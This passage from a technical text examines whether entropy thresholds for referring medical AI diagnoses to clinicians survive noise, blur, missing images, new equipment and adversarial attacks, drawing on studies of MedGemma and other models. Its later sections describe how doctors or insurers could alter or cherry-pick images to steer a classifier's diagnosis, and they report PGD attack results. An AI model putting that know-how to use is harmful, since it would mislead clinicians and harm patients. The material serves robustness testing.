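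Suppose noise in the image adds a random amount to z, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The noise is as likely to move z towards disease as towards health, but it still changes many decisions.

| z on the clean image | Entropy (nats) | Decision on the clean image | Chance of referral with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | Refer | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | Refer | 78% |
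| 1 | 0.58 | Refer | 64% |
| 2 | 0.37 | Answer | 27% |
| 3 | 0.19 | Answer | 5% |

With noise, a borderline case at z = 0.5 is not referred about 22% of the time. The noise pushes z above 1.386 about 19% of the time, making the classifier confidently report disease, and below −1.386 about 3% of the time, making it confidently report health. A confident case at z = 3 goes to a reviewer about 5% of the time.

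The two effects can hide each other in a clinic's statistics. If 900 of 1,000 patients have z = 3 and 100 have z = 0.5, the classifier refers the 100 borderline patients on clean images. With noise, it refers about 78 of them plus 48 of the confident cases, or about 126 in all. Someone watching only the referral rate would think the system had become more cautious, although about 22 patients who needed a review no longer get one.

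Stronger noise makes borderline cases less likely to reach a reviewer. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, a case at z = 0.5 is not referred about 65% of the time, because most draws move z out of the referral zone in one direction or the other. A case at z = 3 is referred 22% of the time and gets the opposite answer, with confidence, 7% of the time.

Distance from the decision boundary predicts, though imperfectly, which answers are unstable under real perturbations. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested MedGemma, a medical model that answers written questions about images. They asked it yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays and reworded each question about five times. After fine-tuning, the model correctly answered 91% of 861 questions from PadChest, a dataset outside its training data,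 but it changed its answer to 13% of them under at least one rewording.

The unstable answers, which changed when the question was reworded, had about 0.17 nats more entropy than the stable ones. A randomly chosen unstable answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen stable one 82% of the time. When the researchers set aside the most uncertain 20% of questions, 5.7% of the remaining answers still changed under rewording. The threshold therefore missed roughly a third of all the unstable answers. Although rewording a question differs from adding noise to an image, the result suggests that entropy on the clean input gives a useful but incomplete warning of instability.

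### Averaging noisy copies

Noise seems as if it ought to raise entropy, and there is a theorem that looks like a proof of this. Entropy is a concave function, so by Jensen's inequality the entropy of an average prediction is at least as large as the average entropy of the individual predictions:

H(average of the predictions) ≥ average of H(each prediction)

Suppose two noisy copies of the borderline image have z = 2 and z = −1. Their probabilities of disease are 0.88 and 0.27, and their entropies are 0.37 and 0.58 nats, for an average entropy of 0.47. The average probability is 0.575, which has an entropy of 0.68 nats. This is 0.21 nats higher than the average entropy because the copies disagree. Smith and Gal use the same subtraction to calculate mutual information, but with dropout passes instead of noisy copies of the image.

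But a deployed classifier usually receives only one noisy image. If that image is the copy with z = 2, its entropy is 0.37 nats and the classifier answers, even though the clean image had an entropy of 0.66 nats and would have gone to a reviewer. Jensen's inequality doesn't rule this out, because it compares the entropy of the average prediction with the entropies of the noisy copies, not with that of the clean image. If a clean image gives probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) and every noisy copy gives (0.9, 0.1), even the average prediction has a lower entropy than the clean one, 0.33 nats against 0.69.

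A service can create noisy copies of each image and average the predictions. For the normally distributed noise above, this raises the entropy of the case at z = 3 from 0.19 to about 0.25 nats, because the average probability moves towards one half. But the service has to run the network once per copy, and averaging cannot undo a defect that all the copies share, such as blur in the original photograph.

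### Five assumptions about noise

A threshold that works on clean validation cases will also work on noisy ones if five assumptions hold. Each can fail even when some of the others hold.

1. Perturbation raises uncertainty. The case that moves from z = 0.5 to z = 2 is a counterexample. A model that ignores the image is another, because nothing that happens to the image can change its entropy. *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) reports that medical vision-language models gave some answers about chest X-rays that did not change when the researchers removed the X-ray, and that these answers had low entropy, so an uncertainty threshold would let them through. Actual degradation does not reliably make such models abstain either. Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, added noise or blur until MedGemma's share of confident correct answers was no better than always naming the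 commonest class would achieve, and it still gave a diagnosis instead of choosing "I don't know" in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the type of damage.

2. Errors stay ranked as more uncertain than correct answers. Suppose a correct answer has an entropy of 0.20 nats and an error has 0.60. If noise raises them to 0.66 and 0.62, uncertainty has gone up for both, yet the correct answer is now the more uncertain of the two. Any threshold that refers the error also refers the correct answer.

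3. Deployed inputs resemble the calibration inputs, meaning the cases that the clinic used to set τ. Imagine a new camera with higher contrast that doubles every z. No diagnosis changes and the cases keep their order, but a case at z = 1 moves to 2, and its entropy drops from 0.58 to 0.37 nats. Every case that used to lie between 0.69 and 1.386 in either direction now escapes review. Lowering τ from 0.50 to 0.22 would restore the old decisions exactly, if the clinic knew that it had to.

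4. The perturbation is of known type and size. Suppose a clinic has tested shifts in z of up to 1 and found that a case at z = 3 always gets the same confident answer. A shift of −2 takes it to 1 and sends it to a reviewer, which wastes some time. A shift of −5 takes it to −2, where the classifier confidently gives the opposite answer. The test with small shifts gave no hint of the second outcome, and the intermediate result, a referral, would even have looked reassuring.

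5. The perturbation does not depend on whether the prediction is right. Recall the classifier that makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and refers 70 of them. If a fault lowers the entropy of 70 randomly chosen images enough to prevent referral, it will hit about five of the referred errors, and silent errors rise from 30 to 35. An attacker who knows the right answers can choose the 70 referred errors instead. Silent errors then rise to 100, although the number of altered images is the same. Accidental noise can also break this assumption, for example if the sickest patients are the ones who cannot lie still in the scanner and are also the hardest to diagnose.

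The camera example is artificial, but a change of data source can be worse than a uniform rescaling. Sadanandan and Behzadan compared one fine-tuned version of MedGemma with an average of five. The average had the better risk-coverage curve on questions about images from MIMIC-CXR, the collection that supplied the training images. On PadChest, at an error rate of 5%, the single version could answer 88.5% of questions and the average only 23.8%. A team that chose its uncertainty method using MIMIC-CXR would therefore have chosen the worse one for PadChest. Sadanandan and Behzadan recommend resetting entropy thresholds on validation data from each site.

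### High confidence far from the training data

Many networks produce almost no uncertainty on inputs very unlike their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged. The result covers the usual fully connected, convolutional and residual designs.

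The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Multiplying an input by a growing number α moves it outwards along a straight line. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the input eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless two classes share the highest rate, the logit of the class with the highest rate eventually exceeds all the others by a growing margin, and that class's softmax probability approaches 1.

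Suppose that z = 0.5α in the outermost region. At α = 1, z is 0.5 and the classifier refers the case. At α = 4, z is 2 and the classifier answers. At α = 20, z is 10 and the entropy is about 0.0005 nats. Any entropy threshold above zero fails to refer an input that is far enough away. Temperature scaling only increases the distance at which this happens.

The theorem applies to almost every direction if no two classes have identical linear parts in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network. They also prove that radial basis function networks give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from their training data, so the high confidence of ReLU networks there does not extend to all classifiers.

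Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, however, so α cannot grow without limit when the input is an image. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem therefore does not directly apply to images, although models do make confident predictions on meaningless images. The theorem is a more immediate concern for inputs without a natural limit, such as laboratory results or elapsed time.

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proved under a similar condition that moving a single feature far from the training data is enough to drive a ReLU classifier to a fixed prediction. The maximum probability, predictive entropy and mutual information all settle at constant values, including for ensembles and dropout. If half the networks in an ensemble become certain of one class and half of another, the predictive entropy settles at ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats and the system refers the case. If they all become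 certain of the same class, the entropy settles at zero and the system does not refer it. Referral then depends on whether the networks disagree in that direction, and moving the feature even further does not raise the uncertainty score.

Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, study a medical case of this. Their network predicts the stage of disease from a brain scan, the scan's date and the patient's earlier results. The scan may look ordinary even when its date is years beyond anything in the training data. They trained on visits from 2005 to 2008 and tested on visits from 2016 to 2025. They also proved that a standard ReLU classifier becomes overconfident when it predicts that far ahead. Treating the last layer's weights as uncertain reduced this overconfidence and improved the long-term predictions, though the later visits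 supplied only 103 observations.

Their remedy builds on *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020). That title somewhat overstates the result. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), by the same three researchers, shows that Bayesian ReLU networks can still underestimate uncertainty very far from the data, and it introduces an extension that makes uncertainty approach its maximum there.

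Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single layer normalisation, a common step that rescales the values inside a network, keeps the network's expected output within a fixed limit for every possible input. Their proof covers infinitely wide networks trained with squared error, and small real networks behaved the same way in their experiments. This limit removes the unlimited growth behind the theorem of Hein and colleagues, but it does not ensure referral, because a classifier whose z levels off at 10 is still almost certain of its answer.

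### What each assumption protects

The five assumptions matter for different groups of patients. For each group in the 1,000 cases from the clean validation data, the table shows which assumption most affects whether the group is the size the clinic expects.

| | Answered automatically | Referred to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 770 useful answers: the perturbation is of known type and size | 130 needless referrals: deployed inputs resemble the calibration inputs |
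| Wrong | 30 silent errors: errors stay ranked as more uncertain than correct answers | 70 caught errors: perturbation raises uncertainty, and does not depend on whether the prediction is right |

Noise can raise the score of one of the 770 useful answers above τ, which sends a correct answer to review, or change the diagnosis while the score stays low, which adds a silent error. A known limit on the perturbation protects against both for cases far enough from τ and from the decision boundary. When noise does cause new errors, catching them depends on the ranking assumption, which places errors ahead of correct answers in the review queue. The 70 caught errors still go to review as long as neither noise nor an attack lowers their scores.

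The 130 needless referrals depend on the calibration data because those data determine the expected workload. The other three numbers come from the same data, but a clinic notices a change in workload first because it can count referrals without knowing any diagnoses.

The assumptions also conflict. If noise adds 0.3 nats to the uncertainty of every case, every error that was referred before is still referred, but with τ = 0.5 every case that used to lie between 0.2 and 0.5 nats now goes to a reviewer. The model's answers to most of those cases are probably correct. If the reviewers cannot take them all, the clinic has to raise τ, and its patients' safety then depends on whether errors still have higher uncertainty than correct answers.

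## Testing the threshold with noise, blur and new equipment

A corruption test measures how well the five noise assumptions hold for a particular network and threshold. The tester corrupts labelled images by increasing amounts and runs every version through the classifier, keeping the threshold τ at the value chosen on clean images. At each severity, they record accuracy, the referral rate, the number of silent errors and how well the uncertainty score ranks errors above correct answers, usually measured by AUROC.

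The tester should interpret these numbers together. If the referral rate rises with the damage and the AUROC stays high, the threshold takes more of the reviewers' time but still catches most errors. If the referral rate rises while the AUROC drops towards 0.5, the extra referrals are close to random. If accuracy falls and the referral rate doesn't change, the threshold is probably missing many of the new errors. In triage, the tester should count missed disease separately, as on clean images.

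*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) made this kind of test standard by comparing several uncertainty methods on corrupted photographs, text and other data. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the corruption increased, and good calibration on clean data did not predict good calibration on corrupted data. Temperature scaling did poorly because engineers fit it to clean data, while ensembles generally did best.

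Later results on ensembles are mixed. *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* (Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) compared five methods on skin-lesion images from 18 sources. On the source where every method was least accurate, the ensemble got 72% right and the next-best method 63%. But on chest X-rays from a new source, Sadanandan and Behzadan's averaged model could answer far fewer questions than a single model. An ensemble is a reasonable first choice, but a clinic still has to test it.

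The tester also has to decide how much image damage makes a fair test. In *MedQ-Deg*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) showed three radiologists each kind of damage across a continuous range of severity. The radiologists marked the level at which the diagnostic features were still intact and the level at which a diagnosis was difficult but possible. Beyond the second level, even an expert may be unable to make a diagnosis, so the classifier should refer the case regardless of its confidence score.

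### MedGemma as the image fades

In an October 2026 study, Hao and Floresca tracked individual images from clean to completely black, whereas most corruption tests compare averages at a few severities. They started with three vision-language models, but two gave almost the same response to every image in most tests, so the main results cover only MedGemma.

The images came from three public collections: retinal photographs with five grades of diabetic retinopathy (APTOS), skin lesions with seven diagnoses (HAM10000), and radiology images with yes-or-no questions (VQA-RAD). Each question listed the possible answers as lettered options, followed by "I don't know". Hao and Floresca computed the entropy of these letters' probabilities and set τ at 0.30 nats.

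They kept only cases that MedGemma answered correctly on the clean image with entropy below τ, up to 64 per class. This left 256 retinal photographs, 346 skin lesions and 128 radiology questions. A clinic using this threshold would have answered all of them automatically. They then added noise or blur at 15 severity levels, from 0 (clean) to 14 (an all-black image).

The table shows how MedGemma behaved at the breaking severity, the first level at which its rate of confident correct answers was no higher than the accuracy of always naming the largest class. That accuracy is 25% for the retinal photographs, 18.5% for the skin lesions and 50% for the radiology questions.

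| Images and damage | Breaking severity | Still gave an answer | Wrong answer | Wrong answer with entropy below τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, noise | 4 | 64.8% | 37.9% | 16.8% |
| Retina, blur | 7 | 16.0% | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Skin, noise | 3 | 100% | 63.6% | 9.0% |
| Skin, blur | 5 | 100% | 65.0% | 17.1% |
| Radiology, noise | 8 | 84.4% | 17.2% | 6.2% |
| Radiology, blur | 7 | 86.7% | 19.5% | 8.6% |

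The third column counts every case in which MedGemma did not choose "I don't know", whatever its entropy. The last column shows the silent errors that would remain if a clinic also applied the entropy threshold, which catches between 56% and 86% of the wrong answers.

A clinic using both safeguards would refer between 43% and 94% of these cases, though it referred none of them when the images were clean. Between 13% and 63% of the answers it still gave automatically would be wrong. So although entropy often rose with the damage, the cases left below τ were no longer safe to answer automatically.

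The threshold stopped working on the skin lesions as blur increased. About 26% of the wrong answers had entropy below τ at the breaking severity, and 78.5% did from there to the last level before the black image. Since about 80% of MedGemma's answers were wrong at severities 7 and 10, silent errors (wrong answers with entropy below τ) probably made up more than half of the sample. Entropy rose under moderate blur and fell again under heavy blur, so a test that stopped at moderate blur would have made the threshold look reliable.

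Given the black image, which contains no evidence, MedGemma diagnosed actinic keratosis, a precancerous skin lesion, in all 346 skin cases. On the retinal task it chose "I don't know" every time. On the radiology questions it answered "no" 81 times and "yes" 32 times, and abstained 15 times. In the noise series, 37 radiology answers stayed correct at every severity, including the black image. The right answer was "no" in 34 of them, so they are weak evidence of robustness.

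### How much depends on the order of the options

Hao and Floresca repeated the test with the options in reverse order, which put "I don't know" first. MedGemma had always abstained on a black retinal photograph in the original order, but it never did in the reverse order. On 120 clean radiology questions, it answered "no" 66% of the time in the original order and "yes" 78% of the time in the reverse order. Only 40% of the selected skin cases were still correct and confident on the clean image.

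The lowest figure in the table, 16% for blurred retinal photographs, rises to 83% with the options reversed and falls to 9% with "I don't know" in the middle. It rises to 72% if the breaking severity depends on the most common class among all the cases MedGemma first got right, rather than in the balanced sample. The skin-lesion result is more stable, with MedGemma still answering at least 69% of the time under every option order tested. A clinic that changes the wording or layout of the prompt would need to run the test again.

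The threshold was also unsuitable for a clinic. Hao and Floresca took τ = 0.30 nats from related work instead of setting it on validation cases. On the full clean collections, 20% to 25% of all cases got a wrong answer with entropy below τ, and 29% to 38% of the answers below the threshold were wrong. A clinic that drew a risk-coverage curve would have chosen a different τ or rejected the model.

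The test followed only cases that MedGemma initially got right, so its percentages are not failure rates for all patients. The noise and blur were artificial, and resizing the images before damaging them moved the breaking point by one or two severity levels. Damaging the questions had a similar effect to damaging the images. When random letters replaced half the characters in the radiology questions, accuracy fell to 44%, but MedGemma abstained only 13% of the time.

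### Forty models on damaged scans

Liu and colleagues tested many more models on a wider range of damage, though at only two severities besides the clean images. Their test set, MedQ-Deg, contains 24,894 question-answer pairs covering seven types of medical imaging and 18 types of damage. The 40 models include commercial systems such as GPT-5, open general models and medical models such as MedGemma. In one example, a model correctly found a liver lesion on a clean CT scan. After the researchers added artefacts that left the lesion visible, the model reported with similarly high confidence that there was no lesion.

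To measure confidence, they asked each model the same question ten times and computed the entropy H of its answers. With K options, confidence is

C = 1 − H / ln K

so ten identical answers give a confidence of 1, and answers spread evenly over all the options give 0. Their main measure, Calibration Shift, is the average confidence minus the accuracy. They found that all the models were overconfident on damaged images and that the gap widened as the damage increased.

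This is evidence against relying on confidence, but it doesn't show how many errors would stay below a threshold. Suppose accuracy drops from 70% to 50% while average confidence drops from 0.90 to 0.75. Calibration Shift rises from 0.20 to 0.25, even though the model is less confident and a fixed threshold would probably refer more cases. C also doesn't estimate the chance that an answer is right. With four options and a 7–3 split between two of them, C is 0.56, so a model that was right 70% of the time on such questions would count as underconfident.

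The loss of accuracy was also smaller than the paper's description of a collapse suggests. The 40 models scored an average of 36.6% across both levels of damage and six kinds of task, 3.0 percentage points below their score on clean images. The drop was steeper at the second level. Many models barely changed under mild damage and then deteriorated quickly, so a clinic that tests only mild damage may miss the point where its threshold fails.

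The commercial models' accuracy also depended on the type of damage. It fell by about 5 points with scanner artefacts, about 4 with patient movement, and about 3 with either noise or blur and low resolution. Tests that add only general-purpose noise and blur, which are easy to apply, therefore miss some of the damage that does the most harm in a hospital.

### Black and missing images

Some models answer questions about an image even when none is supplied. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mirage* with models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 (all since superseded). On average, more than 60% of the time, the models described visual details without expressing any doubt. With the extra instructions that evaluators commonly add to prompts, most did so 90% to 100% of the time.

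The researchers then asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to diagnose each of five kinds of missing medical image. It often answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but overall it more often named a disease, including melanoma and heart attacks that would need immediate treatment. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore be diagnosed with melanoma. The diagnoses varied between attempts, so entropy computed over repeated answers might have been high, although each answer on its own sounded certain. Software that checks for a missing or black file before running the model would avoid the problem without an uncertainty score.

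Asadi and colleagues also found that four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six common benchmarks when they got no images. Medical benchmarks were among the easiest to answer this way. The researchers trained a small text-only model that beat radiologists by more than 10% on questions about chest X-rays, using only patterns in the questions.

This complicates corruption tests that take their questions from such benchmarks. If a model can guess the answer from the wording, blurring the image won't change its accuracy or confidence, and the threshold will seem more robust than it is. The radiologists who checked MedQ-Deg removed questions that could be trivially answered from the text. But one of its sources is a benchmark that Asadi and colleagues found vulnerable, and they argue that people cannot spot all the hidden clues. A tester should run the questions without images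 first and treat that accuracy as the floor.

Black images can also help to train better confidence. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, trained two models, including MedGemma, to give a confidence score with each answer. They showed the models each question with the real image and with a black one, and with the original answer options and altered ones. During training, they penalised the difference between the change in confidence and the change in accuracy:

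penalty = [(change in confidence) − (change in accuracy)]²

If removing the image lowers a model's accuracy on a question from 80% to 30%, its stated confidence should also drop by 50 percentage points. Training MedGemma to follow this rule raised the AUROC of its stated confidence from 0.63 to 0.93 on the benchmark that supplied the training questions. The gains were much smaller on unfamiliar questions. AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.64 on a second benchmark and stayed near 0.5 on a third, harder one.

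### A new source of retinal photographs

A change of equipment or patients can damage a threshold more than noise can. In *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (July 2026), Mardhani studied small classifiers built on RETFound, a network pretrained on retinal images, to detect retinopathy serious enough for a specialist to examine. The best classifier used a method intended to raise uncertainty for images far from the training data.

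On 366 validation images from APTOS, which also supplied the training images, this classifier missed three patients with serious disease. Referring the 73 images with the highest entropy (about 20%) left no missed cases among the other 293. About 129 of those 293 had serious disease, so the true miss rate could still be about 2%. Mardhani also chose this version of the classifier for its high sensitivity, so the result may look better than it would on new images.

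On 1,878 images from another collection, DDR, the same classifier, without retraining, missed 616 of the 844 patients with serious disease. Referring the 20% of images with the highest entropy would have caught 97 of these misses and left 519. Referring a random 20% would have caught about 123, so entropy was slightly worse than chance at finding the missed patients.

DDR is a harder collection, but this does not explain the failure. A classifier trained on DDR itself missed 129 patients, and referring the most uncertain 20% by entropy reduced that to 72. Referral caught 44% of the misses, compared with 16% for the transferred classifier.

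Mardhani let τ vary to keep coverage at about 80% on each collection, so the result already includes the adjustment a clinic would make by resetting τ to restore its usual workload. The uncertainty scores ranked the errors wrongly, and no choice of τ can correct that. Recalibration at a new site is still worthwhile, but the clinic also needs labelled local cases to check the ranking. Without them, it would have seen a normal referral rate while the classifier missed most of the serious disease.

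### When entropy does flag damage

Entropy often rises when accuracy falls, which makes it useful for referral. In Koole and colleagues' skin-lesion collection, images from the Royal Prince Alfred Hospital had the highest average entropy of any source and the lowest accuracy, for all five uncertainty methods. An entropy threshold would therefore have sent more of that hospital's images to reviewers.

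Part of the uncertainty may have come from the background. The hospital photographed lesions on white, while the other sources had black backgrounds. Koole and colleagues replaced white with black in 16 images, and entropy in the decision between malignant and non-malignant fell for all five methods. Average entropy fell from 0.50 to 0.43 nats for an ensemble, and from 0.28 to 0.06 for DropConnect, which resembles dropout but switches off connections instead of units. With τ = 0.2, the change for DropConnect is enough to move a typical image from referral to an automatic answer.

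The test is too small to show whether the answers became more accurate, and the edit altered the light and contrast around the lesion. Still, it suggests that something irrelevant to the diagnosis can determine whether a case is referred to a person. Here it made the classifier less confident, but irrelevant details can also make it more confident. The researchers noticed that almost all the harmless-looking lesions with the lowest entropy had a measurement marker in the picture. Clinicians add a marker when they think a lesion is worth measuring, so extra confidence on those images is dangerous.

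Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal (2026), in *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation*, report one of the more encouraging results for noise. Their network outlines brain tumours on simulated MRI scans. They measured accuracy by the Dice score, where 1 is a perfect match. The score is twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the sum of their areas. They counted a slice as a failure if its Dice score was below 0.65, and measured uncertainty by using 30 dropout passes to compute the average entropy over the slice. The table shows results at the third of five severities.

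| Damage | Average Dice score | AUROC for detecting failures |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast change | 0.205 | 0.992 |
| Noise | 0.911 | 0.843 |
| Blocked-out patches | 0.793 | 0.293 |
| Motion blur | 0.948 | 0.252 |
| Low resolution | 0.932 | 0.160 |
| Defocus blur | 0.948 | 0.109 |

Entropy detected failures well under noise and contrast changes. Under the other four types of damage, successful slices tended to have higher entropy than failures. With defocus blur, a randomly chosen successful slice had higher entropy than a randomly chosen failure 89% of the time, so a threshold would tend to refer successful slices first. The high Dice scores suggest that the low values probably rest on few failures. The value for contrast is also of limited use, because most outlines were failures and a safe threshold would have to refer nearly all slices.

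The paper also gives a different Dice score for noise, 0.486, for the same network and severity. The lower score comes from a single pass without dropout on all 400 test slices, and the higher one from the average of 30 passes on 120 slices that contain tumour. Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal attribute the higher score to averaging, but with blocked-out patches the score was lower after averaging 30 passes (0.793) than with one pass (0.900).

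The choice of slices may explain most of the difference. About 47% of the slices in the collection contain tumour. Suppose the test set has the same mix, the network scores 0.911 on slices with tumour, and noise makes it draw false tumours on all the others, each scoring zero. The overall average would be 0.43, not far from 0.486. If this happened, both scores can be right, but the AUROC of 0.843 doesn't cover the false tumours, because the failure test left out healthy slices. It was also measured on mostly good outlines, not on the drop to 0.486 that makes a safeguard seem necessary.

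### Why confidence can return as evidence disappears

Much of this evidence fits a simple account in which a network combines information from the image with a default, the answer it would give with no image. If the default is spread almost evenly over the classes, entropy rises as image information is lost. If the default strongly favours one class and the image information favours another, entropy rises until the two are about balanced, then falls as the default dominates.

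Suppose two networks classify skin images as harmless mole, atypical mole or melanoma. In both, a clean image of a melanoma adds 8 to the melanoma logit, and damage to the image reduces this contribution. The first network has no default, so its other two logits are zero. The second has a default that adds 4 to the "harmless mole" logit.

| Evidence left | Entropy without a default | Entropy with a default | Answer with a default |
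|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 | 0.09 | Melanoma |
| 75% | 0.03 | 0.38 | Melanoma |
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.74 | Tie |
| 25% | 0.67 | 0.44 | Harmless mole |
| 0% | 1.10 | 0.18 | Harmless mole |

With τ = 0.30, the network without a default gives the correct answer until between half and a quarter of the evidence is left, and then refers the case. The network with a default also starts with the correct answer and refers the case when the damage is moderate. As the damage increases further, it answers "harmless mole" with entropy well below τ, so those patients would not reach a reviewer.

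MedGemma's results on blurred skin lesions fit this pattern, and its answer to a black image is plainly a default. On the retinal photographs the default was "I don't know", which made the system look cautious until the researchers moved that option. The transferred retinopathy classifier may also have fallen back on a default, since it labelled 81% of the DDR images as not needing a specialist, although 45% of the patients had serious disease. In the segmentation study, the natural default is healthy background, which makes up about 99% of the pixels. If blur hides a small tumour completely, the network may draw no outline, and the slice then has no uncertain border to raise its entropy. Noise and contrast changes seem more likely to add conflicting evidence than to leave no evidence against the default, which would explain why entropy detected those failures better.

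The question can supply the default as well. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, measure this with the Prior Harnessing Index:

PHI = ln P(correct answer given the question) − ln P(correct answer given a neutral question)

The model gets no image in either case. Hao and Floresca calculated the index for MedGemma on the radiology questions. It averaged 2.43 nats for the cases they had selected as correct and confident, so the real question typically made the right answer about eleven times as probable as a neutral question did. For the other cases the average was 1.00, a factor of less than three. At the breaking severity, the model was also somewhat more likely to answer cases with a high index (AUROC about 0.66).

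Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that models sometimes form a false picture internally instead of guessing from the text, and that cleaning up the questions would not prevent this. The idea that these are two separate causes is still a hypothesis. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of a 32-billion-parameter model to recognise answers that the image had probably not influenced. On radiology questions, the classifiers were right 96% of the time when comparing two matched responses, but only 72% with a single response, which is all a clinic would normally have.

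A clinic can look for a default without knowing any diagnoses, by checking whether answers bunch together as images get worse. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *BRUCE*, define entropy collapse as

1 − (entropy of answers on damaged images) / (entropy of answers on clean images)

This entropy measures how answers are spread over a set of images, not how sure the model is about any one image. When MedGemma gave the same diagnosis for all 346 blacked-out skin images, the collapse was 1, the maximum. For the radiology questions it was only about 0.14, because the model still answered both "yes" and "no" when the images were black. The model can have different default answers for different questions, so a mix of answers does not show that it is using the images.

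## Testing with attacks that aim to change the diagnosis

An attack test is a corruption test that uses adversarial perturbations instead of noise and blur. The tester again keeps the threshold τ fixed and counts the wrong answers whose uncertainty score stays below τ. A clinic should worry more about the result if someone has a reason to attack its classifier.

### Who would alter a medical image

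The most likely motive for an attack is money, and *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2018) describes several people and companies that could profit. American dermatologists often earn a fee for each procedure, and one in Florida went to prison for 22 years after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. If insurers required a classifier to confirm that surgery was needed, a doctor like him could alter the photographs so that it always did. A company testing a cancer drug could alter chest scans to make the tumours seem smaller. An insurer could alter mildly abnormal retinal photographs to avoid paying for eye surgery.

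Submitting another patient's image would be simpler than altering the pixels, but retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often distinctive enough to identify a patient, so software could catch the swap by comparing the image with earlier ones. A small change to the pixels should pass this check because the patient stays recognisable. The attacker could also choose borderline cases, where specialists disagree and a reviewer would struggle to prove fraud.

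These examples are hypothetical. A later article in *Science*, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), focuses more on insurance claims, where doctors and hospitals already look for combinations of billing codes that pay more. In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), Finlayson wrote that he could find no insurer or regulator using image classifiers to approve claims. He thought attacks meant to hurt patients were unlikely, since people have known how to hack pacemakers for over a decade and few seem to have wanted to. He also thought other problems, such as a change in the patient population, were far more important.

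Later publications add little evidence of real attacks. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (2019) calls the threat "somewhat theoretical at present". A review of attacks in ophthalmology, *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), still relies on the hypothetical example from 2018. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) names drug companies and healthcare providers as possible attackers, but it concerns language models and describes only what those attackers could do.

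An attack on individual pixels also requires access to the image file after the camera creates it and before the classifier reads it. Hospitals could detect such changes by having the camera store a hash, a short code computed from the file, for later comparison. Finlayson thinks doctors would be more comfortable rotating or rescaling an image, or choosing the most favourable of several photographs, than changing individual pixels. The hash would not reveal that a doctor had chosen between photographs.

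Selecting among photographs can make a confident diagnosis much more likely. Suppose a borderline lesion has an average z of 0.5, where z is again the disease logit minus the other logit, and z varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 1. With τ = 0.5 nats, one photograph gives a confident diagnosis of disease about 19% of the time. A doctor who takes ten, runs them through the classifier and submits the one with the highest z gets that diagnosis about 88% of the time. Every photograph is genuine, but the variation no longer resembles random noise because the doctor has chosen the photograph for its effect on the answer.

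Pixel-level attacks therefore seem a minor threat to most clinics today, but a more serious one where a classifier's answer decides a payment. They are still useful in testing because they search for the worst result that small changes can cause, which random noise is unlikely to produce. Finlayson and colleagues suggested in *Science* that regulators assess how well medical devices resist such attacks.

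### Three medical classifiers under attack

In the 2018 study, Finlayson and colleagues also tested whether such attacks would work. They trained three networks, one each for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, and melanoma. They attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.02, which is about five grey levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They ran the attack white-box and black-box, computing the black-box changes on a separately trained network of the same design.

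| Images | Unaltered: accuracy / average confidence | White-box attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 91.0% / 90.4% | 0.0% / 100.0% | 0.01% / 90.9% |
| Chest X-ray | 94.9% / 96.1% | 0.0% / 100.0% | 15.1% / 92.6% |
| Skin | 87.6% / 94.1% | 0.0% / 100.0% | 37.9% / 92.0% |

With two classes, a threshold of 0.5 nats refers any answer with a confidence below 80%. If the average confidence rounds to 100.0%, at most one image in 400 could have been below 80%, so the threshold would have missed practically every error in the white-box test.

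Under the black-box attack, average confidence stayed close to normal, slightly higher for retinas and slightly lower for the other two. These averages don't show how many errors a threshold would catch, but a clinic monitoring them would have noticed little change. The black-box attack may also be the more realistic one, since medical classifiers often start from the same few public networks and an attacker could train a similar classifier.

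### Why entropy rises and then falls

Other studies report that attacks raise uncertainty. Both results are possible because entropy is highest at the boundary between two classes. An attack that moves the input just past the boundary produces a wrong answer with high entropy, while one that moves it much further produces a confident wrong answer.

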